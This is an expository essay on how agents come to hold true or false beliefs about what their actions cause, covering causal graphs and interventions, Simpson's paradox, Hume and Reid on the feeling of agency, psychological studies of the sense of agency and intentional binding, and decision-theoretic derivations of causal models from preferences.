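# Perceived and actual causation in an agent's beliefs about the consequences of its own actions

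## What it means to be wrong about what one's actions cause

An agent is anything that chooses between actions, and it chooses based on what it believes each action would cause. Those beliefs can be false. Suppose a woman with a cold drinks herbal tea, recovers within three days, and concludes that the tea cured her. The causal link she now believes in, between drinking the tea and recovering, is a perceived one. The actual effect is the difference that drinking the tea makes to her recovery, whatever she believes. Colds also pass without tea, so she would see a quick recovery if the tea worked, and very often if it did nothing.

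Philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have all studied mistakes of this sort, sometimes with little knowledge of each other's work. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, remark that economists and cognitive scientists seldom cite each other on causal beliefs, although both rely on the same formal tool, the causal graph. A causal graph can show exactly what the woman has got wrong, if anything.

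### A causal model of the cold

A causal model is a set of variables together with equations, or probabilities, that fix how each variable depends on its direct causes. A variable is anything that can take more than one value. Three will do for the cold, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no: Home (can she stay at home in bed?), Tea (does she drink the tea?) and Recovery (is she well within three days?). Suppose that the tea takes an hour to brew, so that she mostly drinks it when she is at home anyway. Suppose also that rest speeds recovery and that the tea does nothing at all. The equations are then

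Tea := f(Home, U)

Recovery := g(Home, V)

where f and g are rules, and U and V stand for everything the model leaves out, such as an empty tea tin or a nastier virus. These are structural equations. The sign := marks that they run one way only. A day at home leads her to make tea, but making tea does not give her a day at home.

A causal graph is a drawing of the model, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. Here it is Tea ← Home → Recovery. The woman's beliefs also form a causal model, and its graph is Tea → Recovery. A graph contains less information than the model's equations because it shows which variables depend on which but not how strongly. Two people can therefore agree on every arrow and still disagree about how much the tea helps.

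The arrows get their causal meaning from the idea of an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes intervening on a variable as setting its value by a process that overrides its usual causes without interfering with the rest of the system. Its example is a gas grill. The gas level and the igniter normally determine how high the flame burns, but a cook could instead pour in kerosene and light it with a match. To represent this, the modeller replaces the equation for the flame with a fixed value and keeps every other equation. In the graph, the modeller removes only the arrows into the flame. The notation do(Tea = 1) stands for an intervention that sets Tea to 1. If the woman tossed a coin at the start of each cold and drank tea only on heads, the coin would replace Home in the equation for Tea, just as randomised drug trials aim to replace the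 usual causes of taking a drug.

An agent's deliberate act may not be an intervention, even though she performs it herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous process (one that comes from outside the system) with no essential connection to human action. When the woman makes tea because she is at home, she may act quite freely, but the arrow from Home to Tea is still in place. Her memories of what she did and what followed are therefore observations, with the usual faults of observations.

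### Seeing and doing, in numbers

Suppose that she keeps a record of 200 colds, half of them spent at home and half at work.

| | Tea | No tea |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 64 of 80 recovered (80%) | 16 of 20 recovered (80%) |
| At work | 8 of 20 recovered (40%) | 32 of 80 recovered (40%) |
| All colds | 72 of 100 recovered (72%) | 48 of 100 recovered (48%) |

The probability of recovery among the colds with tea, P(recovery | tea), is 72 per cent. Without tea it is 48 per cent. The gap between the two, known as the contingency, is 24 percentage points. Within each row the tea makes no difference, although the contingency looks like good evidence for it. The overall recovery rate is higher with tea only because 80 of the 100 colds with tea were colds at home.

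P(recovery | do(tea)) is the recovery rate that would result if she drank tea with every cold. Tea does not affect whether she can stay at home or how her body responds to rest. She would therefore still spend half her colds at home, with an 80 per cent chance of quick recovery, and half elsewhere, with a 40 per cent chance, which makes 60 per cent overall. The same calculation for do(no tea) gives 60 per cent, so the actual effect of tea, which is the difference between the two rates, is zero.

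For an action X, an outcome Y and a common cause Z of both, the calculation is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over the values z.

This is the adjustment formula. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) derive it in *The Effects of Interventions* from the two facts just used, that the intervention changes neither how common each value of Z is nor how Y responds to X and Z. The ordinary conditional probability P(Y | X) sums the same terms but weights them by P(Z = z | X) instead of P(Z = z). The whole illusion arises because the weights for the colds with tea are 80 and 20 per cent instead of the correct 50 and 50.

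The same mechanism can make a helpful action look harmful. *Preliminaries*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, gives an example in which 700 patients can choose to take a drug, and half do. Of those who take it, 78 per cent recover, compared with 83 per cent of those who do not, so a patient who looked only at these totals would refuse the drug. But the drug helps both men (93 per cent recover with it and 87 per cent without) and women (73 per cent and 69 per cent). The totals are misleading because women take the drug far more often than men and recover less often whether or not they take it. The adjustment formula gives a recovery rate of 83.2 per cent if everyone took the drug and 78.2 per cent if nobody did.

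It can also hide an effect altogether. Edward Simpson, after whom such reversals are called Simpson's paradox, published figures in 1951 in which treatment seems to make no difference overall, since half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* reproduces the figures for each sex, which show that 61 per cent of treated men recover against 57 per cent of untreated men, and 44 per cent of treated women against 40 per cent of untreated women.

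Comparing like with like can also mislead. Pearl and colleagues swap the two columns of figures in their drug example and make the third variable blood pressure at the end of the study, which the drug partly works by lowering. Sorting the patients by blood pressure hides this benefit and leaves only a toxic side effect, so this time the raw totals give the right answer. If the tea worked by bringing down a fever, the woman would make the same mistake by comparing only colds with equal fevers on the second day. The third variable influenced who took the drug in the original example, but here the drug influences the third variable, and a table of frequencies can't show this difference.

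All of these calculations also assume that the way someone sets the variable has no side effects. *The Effects of Interventions* gives the example of a patient who is forced to take a drug despite his religious objections, and who may not fare like a patient who received it in a trial. Similarly, if a spouse stood over the woman until she finished her tea, do(Tea = 1) might no longer describe what happened.

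### Five ways to be wrong

A false link is a perceived link with no corresponding actual effect. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) give the example of a person who carries a lucky charm. A missed consequence is an actual effect of an action that the agent's beliefs leave out, wholly or in part. The paper illustrates this with the story of a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. The scheme worked for a while, but then people began to breed snakes for the money, many of the snakes escaped, and the city had more cobras than before. The breeding was the missed consequence.

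It is easy to miss an action's effects when they cancel out. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots), but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes a version of this case in which the probabilities are chosen so that the two routes balance. The pill then has no net effect on thrombosis, though it has a component effect along each route. Someone who concluded that the pill has nothing to do with clots would be wrong about both routes, even though the net effect is zero. The mistake would matter to a woman who could not become pregnant, because the pill would only raise her risk.

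An agent can also be right that its action affects an outcome but wrong about how much. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a worker who blames a low bonus on too little effort when the real reason is a hostile manager, and who therefore does not look for a better job. Her effort may well have some effect on her pay, but less than she thinks.

An agent can mistake an effect for a cause. Pearl and colleagues ask students to explain what is wrong with this advice: people who hurry tend to be late for their meetings, so it is better not to hurry. In fact, people hurry because they are late. An agent can also overlook a common cause, as when a firm runs its big advertising campaign every December and credits it with sales that the holidays might have brought anyway.

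A single correlation can lead to several of these errors. When researchers at the University of Winnipeg reported that teenagers who sent many text messages were also more "shallow", journalists took this as proof that texting makes teenagers shallow. As *The Effects of Interventions* points out, shallow teenagers may be more drawn to texting, or some third factor may produce both. Parents who confiscated a teenager's phone to make them less shallow would be assuming that texting is the cause, and if either of the other explanations were correct, taking the phone would not help.

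The five errors overlap. A false link, a missed consequence and a wrong strength are errors about how much difference an action makes. A reversed arrow and an overlooked common cause are errors about causal structure, and agents often misjudge the difference an action makes because of them. Overlooking a common cause led the woman to believe in a false link. In the example with 700 patients, it would lead an agent to misjudge the strength so badly that a benefit looks like a harm, and in Simpson's figures it would lead an agent to miss a consequence.

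An agent that is wrong about what its actions cause can still forecast well. If the woman finds herself drinking tea, she can expect to be well soon, and going by her record she will be right 72 per cent of the time. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that, in general, the graphs X → Y and X ← Y fit the same observed correlations equally well and differ only in what they imply will happen when somebody intervenes. An agent's success in predicting what will follow its actions is therefore weak evidence that it knows what they cause.

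### One recovery and recoveries in general

"This tea cures colds" is a claim about what a kind of action tends to cause, which philosophers call type causation. "The tea cured my cold last week" is a claim about a single action and a single outcome, which is usually called token causation.

A causal claim about a particular event can be true when the corresponding general claim is false, and vice versa. In an example from *The Metaphysics of Causation*, a golfer's ball hits a tree and bounces into the hole. Hitting the tree caused that hole-in-one, though hitting trees does not generally cause holes-in-one. For the opposite case, imagine a tea that raises a cold sufferer's chance of quick recovery from 50 to 60 per cent and never slows recovery. Out of 100 colds treated with it, 60 end quickly, but 50 of those would have ended quickly without it. The tea does cause quick recoveries in general,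 but a drinker who credits it with her own will be wrong five times out of six.

The word "actual" means different things in "actual causation" and "actual effect". Philosophers commonly use "actual causation" for what caused what in a particular case, as distinct from what tends to happen. An "actual effect" is distinct from the effect an agent perceives, and it may be general or particular. The two notions can lead to opposite verdicts. In a standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, while Billy stands ready to throw his own rock if she does not. The window would have broken in any case, so her throw had no actual effect on whether it broke. Almost everyone would still say that Suzy broke the window. Philosophers have worked out definitions of actual causation to capture that judgement. To apply one of them, we hold fixed the fact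 that Billy did not throw, and then ask whether the window would have survived without Suzy's throw.

People usually make claims about what caused a particular event after the fact, and Hitchcock (2021) notes that these claims bear closely on moral responsibility and legal liability. Under the definition proposed in Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, the same event can count as a cause in one model but not in a closely related one, depending on which variables the modeller includes. An agent deciding what to do next mostly needs to know what an action causes in general, but its evidence comes from particular cases, and the cases it sees depend on its own habits.

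Sometimes that evidence is enough, as when the governor saw the cobras multiply, which his beliefs could not explain, and learned that the bounty had been a mistake. Halpern and colleagues contrast him with an imaginary tribe whose members perform a ritual before every dawn because they believe the sun would not rise without it. They have never skipped a day, and each morning the sun rises as their belief predicts. Halpern and colleagues also show that even an agent that does revise its beliefs may never arrive at correct ones, however long it continues. The woman could settle her own question by tossing a coin before each cup of tea, though at two colds a year she would need a century to record 200 colds. When does acting and watching the result correct a false link, a missed consequence, a wrong strength, a reversed arrow or an overlooked common cause, and when does the error remain?

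## Whether agents directly experience their own causing

The woman with a cold has to work out whether the tea helped her, but she doesn't seem to have to work out whether she raised her arm to lift the cup. She would say that she felt herself raise it. If agents can feel their own causing, they can form at least some beliefs about what their actions do without records, coin tosses or adjustment formulas. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether anyone has such a feeling, and psychologists have more recently tried to measure it.

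### Hume on the will and the limbs

The classic denial comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, which is section VII of his first *Enquiry* (1748). Hume held that every simple idea copies something we have previously sensed or felt, which he called an impression. The idea of a cause's power to produce its effect must therefore copy some impression too. Hume could not find one by looking at external objects. When one billiard ball strikes another, we see the first ball move and then the second, but we see nothing that binds the two motions together. He then considered the suggestion that we find the impression in ourselves whenever we move a limb. His argument against it has four steps:

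1. To perceive a power is to perceive whatever in the cause enables it to produce the effect.
2. Anyone who perceived the will's power over the body would therefore know how the will moves a limb, which organs it can move and why, and what it directly produces.
3. Consciousness tells us none of these things.
4. So we do not perceive the will's power over the body.

Hume supports the third step with three observations. First, nobody understands how a thought can move matter, and a secret wish that moved mountains or steered the planets would be no harder to understand. Second, nobody can explain, except from experience, why the will can move the tongue and fingers but not the heart or liver. If we felt a power in the fingers and none in the liver, we would know the will's limits before we tried anything. Third, anatomists had shown that the will moves a limb indirectly. It acts on muscles,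 nerves and "animal spirits" (a fluid then thought to run through the nerves), and these eventually move the limb. So the will's immediate effect is an event that the agent neither intends nor knows about.

Physiologists no longer refer to animal spirits, but the observation has lasted. *The Explicit Sense of Agency* (Reddy, 2020) uses the modern term "executive ignorance" for people's lack of access to how their goals become movements. For example, speakers know which word they are saying but not what their vocal cords are doing to produce it.

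Hume also had a more general argument, which Wood (2014), in *Hume and the Metaphysics of Agency*, distinguishes from the one above. We can conceive of one billiard ball striking another and both coming to rest. We could not conceive of this if the impact and the second ball's motion were necessarily connected. Hume thinks we can likewise conceive of willing a movement without the movement occurring. Several recent philosophers have rejected the view that willing and moving are separable events, but Wood defends it. Either of Hume's arguments could succeed without the other, so a critic who shows that willing and moving are inseparable must still answer his points about the liver and the nerves.

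The first of the four steps is the easiest to doubt. We feel the warmth of a stove without knowing how coal burns, so perhaps we can feel a power without knowing how it works. Hume has another argument that does not need this step. A man whose leg has just become paralysed will often try to move it, and he is as conscious of a power over it as a healthy man is. But the paralysed man has no such power, and "consciousness never deceives", so Hume concludes that neither man is conscious of power.

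A critic can reply that consciousness sometimes deceives, and that the healthy man feels a real power while the paralysed man has only the illusion of one. But if the two men feel exactly the same thing, neither can tell from the feeling alone whether his leg will move, and each has to look to find out.

Hume concludes that we learn what the will can do the same way we learn what fire can do. After one event has followed another many times, the mind comes to expect the second when the first occurs, and we mistake this habit of expectation for perceiving a connection between them. Events themselves "seem conjoined, but never connected". On this view, the woman's belief that she can raise her arm has the same kind of source as her belief about the tea, but it is much better supported because her arm rises nearly every time she wills it and hardly ever when she does not. The contingency is close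 to 100 percentage points, compared with 24 for the tea.

### The reply from Locke and Reid

Hume was attacking the view of John Locke, who thought that we can infer powers from changes we observe, as when fire melts gold, but that our clearest idea of power comes from finding that we can start or stop our own thoughts and movements. Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, took this further. In *Active Power in General*, Reid argues that someone who watches a plant grow knows that something must be causing the growth but does not see what. When he moves his own body, he knows that he is the cause and is conscious of what he does to bring the movement about. Reid thought we would probably have no conception of a cause's activity without this experience.

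One of Reid's arguments against Hume, in *Essays on the Active Powers of the Human Mind* (1788), is that even a false opinion about power requires an idea of power, since nobody can have an opinion about something of which they have no idea. This counts against Hume's earlier *Treatise*, where he says that we never have any idea of power. It is less damaging to the *Enquiry*, where he accepts that we have an idea of power but traces it to habit.

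In his best reply to Hume, Reid agreed that we do not perceive power directly, but held that we are conscious of exerting it through the effort that accompanies a decision to act immediately (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Thomas Reid*). We may overlook this effort when the action is easy, but we can notice it if we pay attention. We then understand power through its exertion and its effects, much as we understand velocity through distance and time. A person can therefore know that she is exerting herself to raise her arm without knowing anything about nerves, so the first step of Hume's argument fails.

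Hume anticipated something like this in a note to the *Enquiry*, where he grants that the feeling of effort enters into the ordinary idea of power. But he points out that we also ascribe power where there is no effort, as with lifeless objects, and that we cannot tell from the feeling what will follow it.

Reid may well be right about where the idea of power comes from, but that does not mean the feeling of effort reveals an actual effect. The paralysed man is right that he is exerting himself but wrong about his leg, which his exertion no longer moves. An agent could know its own efforts perfectly and still have to learn from experience what they bring about.

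### How a brain might recognise its own effects

Psychologists now study this question under the name "sense of agency", which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines as the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. It distinguishes this experience from the fact of who did what and from judgments about that fact. The experience can be mistaken, since a person may feel that she has done something she has not (a false positive), or do something without feeling responsible for the outcome (a false negative).

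The standard explanation of the sense of agency is the comparator model. It grew out of a puzzle about vision that Hermann von Helmholtz studied in the nineteenth century. When we move our eyes, the image on the retina shifts, yet the room seems to stay still. Helmholtz argued that the brain uses the command to move the eyes to predict this shift, then subtracts the predicted shift from the actual one, leaving only the motion of things in the room.

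The comparator model applies the same idea to actions in general. When a person decides to move her arm, her brain sends a motor command to the muscles and, in parallel, a copy of the command (the "efference copy") to an internal model of the arm. The internal model uses the copy to predict what she will see and feel as the arm moves. Signals from the eyes, skin and joints then report what actually happens, and the comparator takes the difference:

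prediction error = predicted sensation − actual sensation

She experiences the movement as her own if the error is zero and attributes it to something else if the error is large. The same subtraction would explain why people cannot tickle themselves, because the brain predicts the touch and cancels it.

With learning, the prediction can extend beyond the body. A person who presses the "close doors" button in a lift expects the doors to close. When they do, the prediction error is zero and she feels that she closed them. If the button is disconnected and the doors close on a timer, her prediction still comes true. The model implies that she will have the same feeling, because the comparator detects a match between what she expected and what happened, whether or not her press had any effect.

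Some neurological and psychiatric patients show that movement and the sense of agency can occur separately. Damage to the medial frontal lobe can cause anarchic hand syndrome, in which the patient's hand reaches for nearby objects and the patient experiences the movements as involuntary. Some people with psychosis experience their own actions as caused by an outside influence. More rarely, they feel that they control events they do not influence.

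The comparator model does not easily explain why agency feels like anything. When an action goes as planned, the comparator's output is zero, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience. According to the encyclopedia, people also often act in order to experience the result. A cook who makes a soufflé tastes and enjoys it, although the comparator ought to have cancelled the predicted sensation. Another difficulty is that people sometimes seem to decide that they did something only after it has happened. Daniel Wegner, an American social psychologist, built a theory on this possibility.

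### Wegner's theory and the "I Spy" experiment

Wegner argued that we infer, rather than perceive, that our thoughts cause our actions, using much the same cues by which we judge that one billiard ball has moved another. On his account, a person feels that she willed an action when three conditions are met: the thought comes just before the action (priority), the thought fits the action (consistency), and the action has no other obvious cause (exclusivity).

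According to Wegner, this inference may be wrong even in ordinary life, because unconscious processes may produce both the thought and the action. The causal graph would then be Thought ← hidden process → Action, which has the same shape as Tea ← Home → Recovery. A person who feels that her thought moved her hand would be overlooking a common cause, as the tea drinker did.

Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested part of the theory in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999). A participant and another person, who was secretly working for the experimenters, rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor slowly around a picture from an *I Spy* children's book, which showed about 50 small objects. After about half a minute, music played through headphones signalled them to stop the cursor within the next few seconds. The participant then rated the stop on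 a scale from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

The participant also heard words through the headphones, supposedly as a mild distraction, while the accomplice heard instructions. On four trials, the accomplice had instructions to steer the cursor to a particular object, such as a swan, and stop there. The participant heard the name of that object 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. On the other trials, the accomplice let the participant choose where to stop.

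Participants rated the forced stops at 52 on average and the stops they were free to make at 56. They rated forced stops higher when they heard the word 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or 1 second after, as the priority condition predicts. Wegner and Wheatley also checked whether hearing a word led participants to make free stops at the object it named, and found no sign that it did.

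The timing result is good evidence that people use cues such as priority. The averages are harder to interpret, because a rating of 52 is near the middle of the scale, where someone with no idea who had stopped the cursor might also put her mark. The experiment also does not establish all of Wegner's theory. The word came from the headphones and the forced stop from the accomplice, so the participant's thought did not cause the stop. This does not show that thoughts fail to cause actions when nobody has arranged things this way, just as optical illusions do not show that people never see what is in front of them.

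### Do people report a feeling or a judgment?

Reddy argues that when participants in experiments of this general kind are asked whether they caused the outcome, they do not know and make their best guess rather than report a feeling.

In a typical experiment, participants first learn that pressing one key brings up a red picture and pressing another brings up a blue one. The experimenters then break the rule on some trials and tell participants that each picture may be caused by them or by something else, such as the computer. Participants tend to say "I did it" when the colour matches the key and to deny it when it does not. The comparator model predicts this, but we would also expect it if participants were unsure and went by the rule they had just learned.

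To separate the two explanations, Reddy looks at cases where a person makes the wrong movement but perceives the right result. Suppose a speaker means to say "da" but says "ba", while the experimenters play "da" into her headphones. The brain's copy of the command does not match the sound, so according to the comparator model she should disown the sound. In such studies, people take credit for the result anyway. They seem to judge by whether the outcome fits their goal.

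What people say about their errors can also differ from how they react to them. Logan and Crump (2010) secretly inserted errors into what typists saw on the screen. The typists slowed down after their own errors but not after the inserted ones, so their motor systems evidently distinguished the two. Their explicit reports of who had made the errors did not follow the same pattern, which is hard to explain if the reports are a direct readout of the motor system.

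Reddy adds that people's reports depend on what they believed beforehand and on a tendency to credit themselves with successes and blame failures on something else. Some participants told experimenters afterwards that they had realised they were not always in control. Reddy suspects that if participants had been certain who was in control, they might have made no false reports.

The argument is persuasive about how people answer "Did you do that?" in a laboratory set up to make the answer unclear. It is less convincing as a case that there is no feeling of agency. A judgment can be based partly on a feeling, just as people usually judge that a room is cold because they feel cold. A patient with an anarchic hand can see whose hand is moving, and the complaint that the movement is involuntary does not seem to be a guess.

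### The judged times of an action and a tone

Psychologists have looked for a measure that does not require anyone to say who did what, and Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras proposed one in 2002. *Temporal Binding, Causation, and Agency* (Hoerl, Lorimer and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2002 experiment. Participants watched a hand rotate on a clock face and pressed a button when they chose, and a tone followed 250 milliseconds later. On some trials they reported where the hand had been when they pressed, and on others where it had been when they heard the tone. The researchers compared these reports with those from trials with only a press or only a tone.

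The press seemed to happen later when it produced a tone, and the tone seemed to happen earlier when a press had produced it, so the gap between them seemed shorter. In another condition, a magnetic pulse to the brain made the participant's hand twitch, and a tone followed after the same delay. The shifts were reversed, with the twitch seeming earlier and the tone later. In a control condition, participants heard only the click of the magnetic device, followed by the tone, and neither sound seemed to shift in time. Haggard and his colleagues called the perceived shortening of the gap between press and tone "intentional binding", and many researchers have since used it as an implicit measure of the sense of agency.

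However, the twitch and the button press differ in more than intention. A participant who presses a button and hears a tone will naturally think the press caused the tone. She has less reason to think a twitch caused it, since a machine produced the twitch. Belief in a causal link, rather than the intention to act, might therefore explain the shrinkage.

Buehner and Humphreys (2009) tested this by keeping the action constant and changing the belief. *A causal view of the sense of agency* (Tramacere, 2021) reports that participants in both conditions responded to one stimulus and then anticipated another, and that the sights, sounds and movements were alike. In one condition the experimenters told participants that their response caused the second stimulus, and in the other that it merely came before it. Participants who believed they were causing the second stimulus showed large and reliable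 shifts in when they perceived events. Participants in the other condition acted just as deliberately, so an intentional action followed by a predictable event is not enough for binding.

Later experiments suggest that it is not necessary either. Hoerl and colleagues list studies that found binding when an experimenter pushed the participant's finger down on the button, when the participant watched another person press it, and when a machine pressed it. Beliefs about cause can also change the order in which events seem to happen. Bechlivanidis and Lagnado found that people led to believe that a later event caused an earlier one may perceive the two in reverse order.

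Defenders of the original interpretation can point out that binding is usually stronger for a person's own voluntary actions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Zapparoli and colleagues, which found binding for other people's actions too, but significantly less of it. One explanation is that causal belief produces some of the binding and the sense of agency adds more. Hoerl and colleagues think causal belief may explain all of it, because acting on something oneself usually gives better grounds for thinking that one event causes the other, and a stronger belief would produce more binding.

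The studies that matched the conditions most closely favour causal belief as the explanation for binding. Tramacere reports that Poonian and colleagues (2015) and Suzuki and colleagues (2019) made the first event equally predictable in its timing and its results whether or not the participant produced it, and found as much binding for external events as for intentional actions. These are only a few experiments, and they conflict with the pooled difference that Zapparoli and colleagues found. Recent reviewers agree that binding is real and replicates well, but disagree about what it measures. Tramacere would keep it as a measure of the sense of agency, but only by redefining that sense as awareness of one's action as a cause.

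Binding also depends partly on what happens after the action. Moore and Haggard (2008) varied how often a tone followed a button press. When the tone was very likely, participants judged the press to be later even on trials without a tone, so expecting a tone was enough. When the tone was less likely, they judged the press to be later only on trials when the tone came, so the tone changed the perceived time of a press that had already happened. Prediction and later inference both seem to contribute to binding, which suggests that the comparator model and Wegner's theory each describe part of the process.

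Binding creates a risk that an agent will reason in a circle about what its actions do. People are more likely to believe that one event caused another if the two are close together in time. If the belief in turn makes the events seem closer, the agent will treat that apparent closeness as confirmation of the belief that helped create it. The distortion is small, and some studies found that binding weakened at delays of 600 to 800 milliseconds and vanished at longer ones, though another found that it persisted when participants expected the delay. Binding might affect a person's judgment about whether a button works, but it cannot explain why anyone believes in a tea whose apparent effect takes three days.

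### When the feeling of having caused something is evidence

A feeling of agency is evidence of an actual effect to the extent that the agent is more likely to have the feeling when the effect is real than when it is not. Suppose the passenger in the lift thinks the button is equally likely to be working or disconnected, and feels she has closed the doors whenever they close within three seconds of her pressing it. If a working button closes them that quickly 90 per cent of the time, and the timer alone does so 10 per cent of the time, the feeling is nine times as likely with a working button. If she has the feeling after one press, she should be 90 per cent sure that the button works. If the timer alone would close the doors within three seconds 90 per cent of the time, the feeling is equally likely either way, and she should still think the chances are even.

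In this example the feeling gives her no information beyond what she gets from seeing the doors close. If she counts the two as separate pieces of evidence, she will multiply nine by nine and become almost 99 per cent sure when she should be only 90 per cent sure. It therefore matters whether reports of agency express a feeling or a judgment. If Reddy is right, "I felt that I did it" is often a conclusion the person has already drawn from the timing, the outcome and her earlier beliefs. When it is, she cannot use it as further support for the same conclusion.

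The feeling does give the agent extra evidence about whether she made a movement herself, because her brain has a copy of its own motor commands, which an onlooker lacks. If somebody lifts her arm by the wrist, she can usually tell that she did not lift it herself, though the movement might look much the same on film. She can still be wrong, as Hume's paralysed man was and some patients are, but this is rare in a healthy body. Her evidence is weaker for outcomes further from her body, because her predictions then depend on what she has learned about buttons, doors and other people, and some of that may be false.

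She learns even less from the absence of the feeling. A comparator can match an outcome only to a prediction, so it cannot match an effect that she did not expect. The governor who paid for dead cobras had no reason to expect that people would breed them, so he would not have felt that he was adding to the city's snakes.

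## Reading causal beliefs from choices

The woman with a cold buys tea, waits an hour for it to brew and drinks it in order to get well. Decision theorists, who study how agents choose when they are unsure what will happen, explain causal belief in terms of behaviour like this. On their account, to perceive a link between tea and recovery is to be disposed to choose tea when one wants to recover. This account does not mention feelings, so it can apply to a company or a computer program as well as to a person. However, people also drink tea because they like the taste, so decision theorists have to separate what an agent wants from what it thinks its actions cause.

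### What Savage took for granted

The standard theory of such choices comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage distinguished acts, which the agent can choose, from states of the world, which it cannot choose and may be unsure about. A consequence is anything that may happen to the agent, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, we can derive a probability for each state and a utility for each consequence, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

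Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* reproduces Savage's example of a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be bad. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. If he breaks a bad egg into the bowl, he loses the other five. The cook is unsure whether the egg is bad but certain what a bad egg would do, because Savage's table of consequences already includes it. A cook who thought bad eggs were harmless would need a different table, and the theory does not explain where either table comes from.

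One can move the causal belief into the states. Heckerman and Shachter consider a smoker deciding whether to quit, and distinguish four states: he gets cancer only if he continues, only if he quits, either way, or neither way. (With *c* possible consequences and *a* available acts, there are at most *c* to the power *a* such states.) The smoker sees his decision as a cause of cancer if he thinks that continuing and quitting might lead to different results in the same state.

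This is a reasonable definition of a perceived link, but the smoker's choice reveals little about which states he believes in. Suppose he puts his risk of cancer at 20 per cent if he continues and 5 per cent if he quits. He may think smoking has a 15 per cent chance of causing his cancer and no chance of preventing it, or a 20 per cent chance of causing it and a 5 per cent chance of preventing it. He would make the same choice in both cases. Offering him a bet wouldn't reveal which he believes either, because he cannot both continue and quit, so nobody will see which state he was in.

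### Deriving the causal model from preferences

*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) derives an agent's causal model from its preferences. The agent ranks interventions, such as do(Tea = 1), and conditional plans, such as "if I am at work, do(Tea = 1); otherwise do nothing". Some variables are external factors, which no intervention can change. We write A ≿ B when the agent likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B when it is indifferent between them.

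The derivation rests on a simple test. Offer a woman tea, and then offer her tea together with guaranteed recovery. If she wants to recover but would give nothing extra for the guarantee, she must think that she will recover once she has drunk the tea. Both offers include tea, so it doesn't matter whether she likes it. If she would pay for the same guarantee without the tea, she thinks the tea makes the difference. In symbols, let *a* be a complete description of the world before she acts, which gives every variable a value. Then

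do(Y = y) ⇝ₐ (Z = z)

is short for the indifference

(if *a* then do(Y = y, Z = z)) ~ (if *a* then do(Y = y)).

Halpern and Piermont impose five axioms on the agent's ranking:

1. *Cancellation.* Take two equally long lists of plans which, in every possible situation, prescribe the same interventions the same number of times. The agent cannot prefer the plans on one list to their counterparts on the other all the way down. In symbols, let h_A(*a*) be the intervention that plan A prescribes in *a*. If the collections {h_A₁(*a*), …, h_Aₙ(*a*)} and {h_B₁(*a*), …, h_Bₙ(*a*)} are equal for every *a*, counting repeats, and Aᵢ ≿ Bᵢ for all i < n, then Bₙ ≿ Aₙ. One special case is that an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, must like A at least as much as C.
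2. *Model uniqueness.* The agent has no doubts about the equations, so once the external factors are fixed it regards at most one complete description as possible. In symbols, for each setting *c* of the external factors U, at most one non-null *a* implies U = *c*. (A description is null if the agent does not care what a plan prescribes there.)
3. *Definiteness.* After any intervention, every other variable has some value. For every *a*, every do(Y = y) and every other variable X, there is an x such that do(Y = y) ⇝ₐ (X = x).
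4. *Centredness.* Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else. If *a* includes Y = y and X = x, then do(Y = y) ⇝ₐ (X = x).
5. *Recursivity.* Causes do not run in a circle. If we write Y → X when some intervention on Y changes the value of X that the agent's ranking implies, then the relation → has no cycles.

Halpern and Piermont prove that a ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if we can represent it with a causal model, a probability *p* over settings of the external factors, and a utility *u* over complete descriptions. The agent then ranks plans by expected utility:

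A ≿ B exactly when Σ p(c) × u(β_A(c)) ≥ Σ p(c) × u(β_B(c)), summed over the settings *c*.

Here β_A(c) is the complete description that, according to the agent's model, results from carrying out plan A when the external factors are *c*. The function β_A assigns an outcome to each state, so it is an act in Savage's sense. Savage assumed such functions, but Halpern and Piermont construct β_A from the agent's preferences.

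### Two sisters with the same tastes

Suppose that two sisters, Ann and Beth, have noticed that days at home, tea and quick recoveries always go together. Whether either can stay at home depends on her employer, an external factor U that is equally likely to be 1 or 0. They agree that Home := U and Tea := Home. But Ann believes Recovery := Tea, and Beth believes Recovery := Home. Ann's graph is therefore Home → Tea → Recovery, while Beth's is Tea ← Home → Recovery. Both value a quick recovery at 10, the nuisance of making tea at −1 and the pay they lose by staying at home at −4. They assign these expected utilities:

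| Intervention | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| do(Tea = 1) | 7 | 2 |
| do(Home = 1) | 5 | 5 |
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| do(Tea = 0) | −2 | 3 |
| do(Home = 1, Tea = 0) | −4 | 6 |

Ann expects that if she always drinks tea, she will recover every time, for a utility of 5 at home and 9 at work, an average of 7. Beth expects tea at work to do nothing, so for her the utilities are 5 and −1, an average of 2. Ann's favourite intervention is Beth's least favourite, and vice versa, although the sisters want the same things and would make the same forecasts if nobody intervened. The guarantee test also separates them. With a cold at work, Ann would sacrifice no utility to add guaranteed recovery to her tea, but Beth would sacrifice as much as 10.

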